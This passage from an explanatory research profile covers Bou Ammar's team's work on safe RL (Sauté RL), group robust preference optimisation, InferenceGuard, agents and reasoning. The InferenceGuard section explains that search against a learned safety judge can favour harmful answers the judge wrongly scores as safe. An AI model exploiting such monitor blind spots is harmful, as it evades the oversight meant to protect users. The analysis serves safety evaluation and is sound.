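c̃ₙ(s, z, a) = c(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and n if z < 0

where n is a large penalty. Because the agent can see z, it can learn to take more risk early on and become more careful as the budget shrinks. All of this happens in the simulated environment, so an existing reinforcement learning algorithm needs almost no changes.

### What the guarantee covers

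The safety guarantee applies when the penalty is infinite. If the problem with that penalty has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, the policy stays within the budget with probability one and has the lowest expected task cost of all policies that do so. The proof is that any positive chance of overspending would make the expected cost infinite.

A computer needs a finite n. For this case Sootla and colleagues made three assumptions:

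- The changed costs are bounded, non-negative and lower semicontinuous, a technical condition on how they may jump.
- The set of possible actions is compact, which for a range of motor commands means that it is closed and bounded.
- The probabilities of the next state change continuously with the present state and action.

They then proved that an optimal policy needs only the current s and z as inputs, and that the lowest expected cost rises towards that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows.

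However, the best policy for a particular n may still be unsafe. Suppose a risky route reduces the task cost by 5 units but has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the safety budget, after which the agent receives a penalty of n = 200 on each of ten steps. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2, which is less than the 5 units saved, so taking the risk is worthwhile. The theorems also don't cover the policies that training finds, which are only approximately optimal.

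### Benchmark results

Sootla and colleagues first tried the method on a pendulum that has to swing upright, with a safety cost for certain angles. They added the safety state to three standard algorithms, trained each with five random starting points, and tested every policy on 100 runs. All the runs stayed within the budget, while the methods that limit the average cost sometimes exceeded it. This is a good result, but 500 runs per algorithm can't establish that a policy stays within the budget with probability one. A policy that exceeded the budget once in 200 runs on average would still have about an 8% chance of staying within it in all 500.

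The next table gives training figures for two more simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, with a budget of 10. In Point Goal, a small robot must reach a goal next to an unsafe region, with a budget of 20. Every method in the table builds on TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO limit the average safety cost, while the CVaR version targets the average of the worst runs.

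| Method | Reacher safety cost: mean / 99th percentile | Point Goal safety cost: mean / 99th percentile | Point Goal task score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no safety limit | 18.15 / 19.36 | 16.18 / 55.08 | 2.89 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 2.77 |
| CPO | 9.95 / 13.18 | 17.92 / 58.04 | 2.93 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 55.05 | 2.96 |
| CVaR version | 7.81 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 33.02 | 2.90 |

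The Point Goal results show why limiting only the average safety cost is a poor safeguard. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO both kept their mean cost below 20, but at least a tenth of their runs had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO had no safety cost in 99% of runs and gave up little of the task score. But its mean cost was 0.19, so the few runs with any cost must have averaged at least 19, and Sootla and colleagues report that some runs in the final tests exceeded the budget.

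They also kept the unsafe region in a fixed place, because the random layouts common in this benchmark can be impossible to solve safely. If no policy can stay within the budget, the infinite-penalty problem has no finite-cost solution and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Although the theory calls for a very large penalty n, training worked better with a moderate one in a double-pendulum task. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but the number rose again at 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems in training.

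Removing the safety state from the same task made the agent too cautious. It had no information about how much budget remained, so it left some unused and did worse at balancing. The safety state also lets a user change the budget after training, since the budget is only the starting value of z. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets. A few of their runs went over budget, and training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved safety.

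### Related work on safety

Sauté RL doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding its safety limit during training, which matters if the agent is learning on a real machine. It also handles only one safety limit at a time. A follow-up from the same team, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), addresses violations during training. Bou Ammar's team later applied the idea of an added safety state to language models in a method called InferenceGuard. The idea remains in use, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites both papers.

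The team also tried other approaches to safety. SAMBA learns a model of the environment with Gaussian processes, which give useful estimates of uncertainty but, as Sootla and colleagues point out, are hard to scale. Another paper, which TU Delft's research repository lists under Bou Ammar's name, applies control Lyapunov functions to robots. Such a function assigns each state a number that the controller must keep reducing until the robot reaches its target, much like the error V in his 2010 work on landing a quadrotor.

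## Research on language models at Huawei and UCL, up to 2026

By 2024 Bou Ammar was publishing on language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning applies to them fairly directly. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens are its policy.

In May 2026, Bou Ammar was still affiliated with both Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence, according to *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives no job titles, so it doesn't show whether he still leads the reinforcement learning team or is still an Honorary Lecturer.

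### Preference optimisation for the worst-off group

Developers often train a language model on human judgements of which of two answers is better. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model π with a copy π_ref from before this training. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it computes

h = log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

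and the loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β controls how far the model may move from π_ref. Training starts at h = 0, where the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

DPO minimises the average loss over all the judgements, so a group that supplied most of them has the most influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, proposed minimising the loss of the worst-off group instead. Bou Ammar was a co-author, as was Ilija Bogunovic of UCL. If L_g(π) is the average loss for group g, the objective is

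min over π of max over g of L_g(π) = min over π of max over α of Σ_g α_g L_g(π)

where the weights α_g are at least zero and add up to one. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

Suppose that group A supplied 80% of the judgements and group B 20%, and that training could lead to either of two models:

| | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
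|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.6 |

Model 1 scores better under ordinary DPO, and model 2 scores better under the group robust method. The robust algorithm produces this result by changing the groups' weights gradually. It samples one judgement at a time, multiplies the weight of the group it came from by exp(η · loss · N/N_g), and rescales the weights to add up to one. Here η is a step size, N the number of judgements and N_g the number from that group. The factor N/N_g corrects for the algorithm sampling small groups less often. If both weights start at 0.5, η is 1 and the losses are those of model 1, one round of average updates gives A a weight of 0.35 and B 0.65. A second round gives 0.23 and 0.77. Each training step on B's judgements then changes the model more than a step on A's.

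The prompt includes the group's name, so the model can give different groups different answers. The groups still compete because they share model parameters.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which DPO has if training changes only the model's final layer. It doesn't cover training the whole network.

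They first tested the method on synthetic data with two groups, comparing it with ordinary preference optimisation and with a simpler correction that weights each judgement by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction came fairly close to the new method. When the groups were the same size but had different patterns of preference, the simpler correction had no effect, while the new method reduced the worst group's loss.

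The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The team replaced the DPO loss with (h − 1/(2β))², which discourages the model from becoming completely certain of the preferred answer. Over five runs, the group robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary version for the country with the worst results, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries.

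In this experiment, the preferred answer was the one most people in the country had chosen, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The training data therefore doesn't distinguish a country split 55 to 45 from one in complete agreement. The method can protect one country's majority from being outweighed by another's, but minority preferences within each country are discarded before training begins.

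The method also requires the groups to be known in advance, and Ramesh and colleagues found that it helps little when the groups are similar in size and difficulty. Focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance too. They offered a setting that balances worst-group and average performance but left how to choose it to later work.

The paper's abbreviation, GRPO, has since come to mean group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method for training models to reason. Bou Ammar's own team now uses it in this sense. Ramesh, Bogunovic and Bou Ammar later worked together on the safety of language models.

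### InferenceGuard

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to steer a model's answers during generation without changing its weights. This approach, known as inference-time alignment, avoids retraining and makes it easier to switch to a different measure of helpfulness or harm.

Their method, InferenceGuard, treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process and takes the safety state z and the large penalty n from Sauté RL. The task cost, which measures how unhelpful an answer is, applies only at the last token, but any token can use up some of the safety budget. Harmless text later in an answer doesn't make up for harmful text earlier.

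The method chooses between unfinished answers by predicting how they will end. It does this with a critic, a small neural network that takes z and the language model's internal activations as inputs. The paper formulates the problem in the "latent space" of these activations, which allows the critic to be smaller than one that takes text as input. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled answers to each training prompt. It predicts the final task cost and the probability that some of the budget will be left at the end.

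The search then works as follows:

1. The language model generates several candidate continuations, each a short block of tokens.
2. If the critic gives a candidate more than a 50% chance of ending within budget, its score is the predicted task cost. Otherwise its score is n.
3. The search keeps the candidates with the lowest scores and extends them, until the answers are complete.
4. It scores complete answers by their actual task cost, or n if they have used up the budget.
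5. If it finds no safe candidate, it samples again and avoids the tokens that failed candidates had in the same positions.

For example, suppose candidate A has a 95% chance of being safe and a predicted task cost of 3, B has 55% and 2, and C has 40% and 1. With n = 100, their scores are 3, 2 and 100. B ranks first even though the critic gives it a 45% chance of going over budget. The search can still drop B later, but with a 50% threshold, most differences in risk don't affect the scores.

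Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 37,400 training samples and 3,400 test samples. They applied it to two seven-billion-parameter models: Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. With InferenceGuard, 91.04% of Alpaca's answers and 100% of Beaver's stayed within a safety budget of 10.

The team compared InferenceGuard with four existing methods. Best-of-N generates several complete answers and picks the best, while beam search extends the most promising partial answers. ARGS adjusts the choice of each token, and RE-Control intervenes in the model's internal activations. All four aim only at helpfulness, so the team added a penalty for safety costs. InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models, and also the highest helpfulness score on Beaver. ARGS could stay safe, but mostly by giving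 very short answers.

The methods that performed closest to InferenceGuard were versions of Best-of-N and beam search with the safety state added by the team. Tracking the budget therefore probably accounts for much of InferenceGuard's advantage over the original methods, with the critic adding to it.

### What "almost surely" covers

The guarantee is the same as Sauté RL's and covers only an optimal policy under an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues also proved that a policy optimal in the latent space is optimal for the text itself, assuming that the model's activations contain everything needed to determine the costs and the next state.

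The system in the experiments only approximates that policy, because it has a finite penalty, a limited number of candidates and a critic that makes mistakes. About 9% of Alpaca's answers went over budget, which would be roughly 300 out of 3,400. Beaver had no failures in 3,400 answers, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,100.

More importantly, the guarantee depends on how the system measures harm. The safety cost came from a second learned model, which the team used both to guide the search and to judge the results. An answer counted as safe if that model gave it a low enough cost. If the model overlooks dangerous advice in a polite tone, for instance, InferenceGuard may choose that advice and still pass the test. Searching through many candidates can make this worse, because it favours low-cost answers, including those whose cost is low by mistake. Human raters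 or a separate safety model would have provided a stronger test.

Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, for future work. They also acknowledge in their impact statement that adversarial manipulation and bias remain risks. Bou Ammar does not appear to have published views on AI safety, alignment or regulation in his own name.

### An agent for data science

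Another line of work uses language models as agents that write and run code. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) describes Agent K, built for Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Agent K starts from a competition's written description and raw data, and handles everything up to submitting its predictions.

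Agent K first works through fixed stages, such as preparing the data and choosing a performance measure, and has to pass tests before moving on. A language model then summarises the solutions that worked, and Agent K uses these summaries as guidance when it tackles competitions without following the fixed stages. The language model's weights don't change, so all the learning is in the agent's stored notes. Grosnit and colleagues report that such summaries let agents perform better in half the time.

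On 81 tasks, Agent K reached a skill rating of 1694, above the median of the Kaggle Masters in the study. Its scores would have earned 9 gold, 8 silver and 12 bronze medals, though only four of the golds and four of the silvers were in competitions that offered prizes. *ML-Master* (2025) cites the work under its original title, which included the claim "kaggle grandmaster level", a rank above Master. The later title refers only to human-level performance.

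### Searching for proofs and bounds

The team has also applied reinforcement learning and search to mathematics. In automated theorem proving, a program usually gets no reward until it completes a proof, so it learns nothing from most attempts. *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having language models propose intermediate statements and giving a reward for each one proved. The system keeps these subgoals in a stack and works on the newest first. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks each step, and a tree search divides its effort between promising partial proofs and those it has rarely tried.

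As of July 2025, Bourbaki had solved 26 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition, by combining two models with seven billion parameters each. The previous best model of that size had solved 10, and a much larger model had solved 49 out of 658. A possible weakness is that the search can earn rewards for proving easy subgoals that don't help prove the main theorem.

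In December 2025 the team turned to sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill a space of n dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact answer only for dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24. For other dimensions they look for upper bounds on the density. The leading method obtains each bound by solving a large optimisation problem, and a single attempt can take days. The person setting up the problem has to choose two geometric parameters and a set of polynomials.

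In *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing*, Tutunov, Maraval and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to choose the parameters and tree search to assemble the polynomials. They obtained new upper bounds in twelve dimensions (4 to 7 and 9 to 16). Like HEBO, the method was designed to make good use of very few trials. It uses a small vocabulary of polynomials and relies on search rather than a large language model.

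### Better reasoning without further training

In its 2026 papers, the team examined how much of a model's reasoning ability comes from reinforcement learning. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct answers. Some researchers think this mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already generate, an effect known as distribution sharpening. If so, a better way of sampling from the model before this training should have a similar effect.

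Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Power sampling draws answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer x and α is above 1, so likely answers become even more likely. Power sampling matched, and sometimes beat, a model trained by reinforcement learning. But their algorithm repeatedly regenerated parts of each answer, so it used about 8.8 times as much compute as ordinary sampling.

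Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, found a faster approximation. They proved that the correct probability for the next token is proportional to

p(token)^α · ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum of p(continuation)^α over every way of finishing the answer after that token. Lowering a model's "temperature", the usual way to make its output less random, leaves out ζ.

Suppose, for example, that a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A there are four equally likely ways to finish, and after B only one. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.6² and B by 0.4², so it picks A 69% of the time. Power sampling also multiplies each weight by ζ, which is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for A and 1 for B. The weights become 0.09 and 0.16, so it picks B 64% of the time. B leads to the most likely complete answer, which has a probability of 0.4,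 while each answer starting with A has a probability of 0.15.

A real model has too many possible continuations to add up, so the algorithm samples a few for each promising token and estimates ζ from them. A statistical correction reduces the resulting bias from the order of 1/M to 1/M², where M is the number of samples. On tests of mathematics, coding and science questions, the method matched or beat a model trained by group relative policy optimisation in several settings. It was also more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's algorithm. This speed-up can't be on the same scale as their figure of 8.8, because combining the two would imply that a method that generates extra text uses less compute than ordinary sampling.

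Nguyen and colleagues then developed an algorithm that works on several partial answers at once. It extends each by a block of tokens, then drops weak ones and copies strong ones based on estimates of ζ. In one version, a small network predicts ζ from the model's internal activations, much as InferenceGuard's critic predicts safety. The paper reports higher accuracy in less time than earlier sampling methods. Work on the technique continues elsewhere, and *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) cites both of the team's papers.

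Power sampling doesn't check whether an answer is correct. It helps when the model's most likely answers tend to be right, but if the model gives a wrong answer high probability, raising α makes that answer even more likely. Reinforcement learning with a reliable checker can correct this error, as long as the model sometimes produces the right answer during training.
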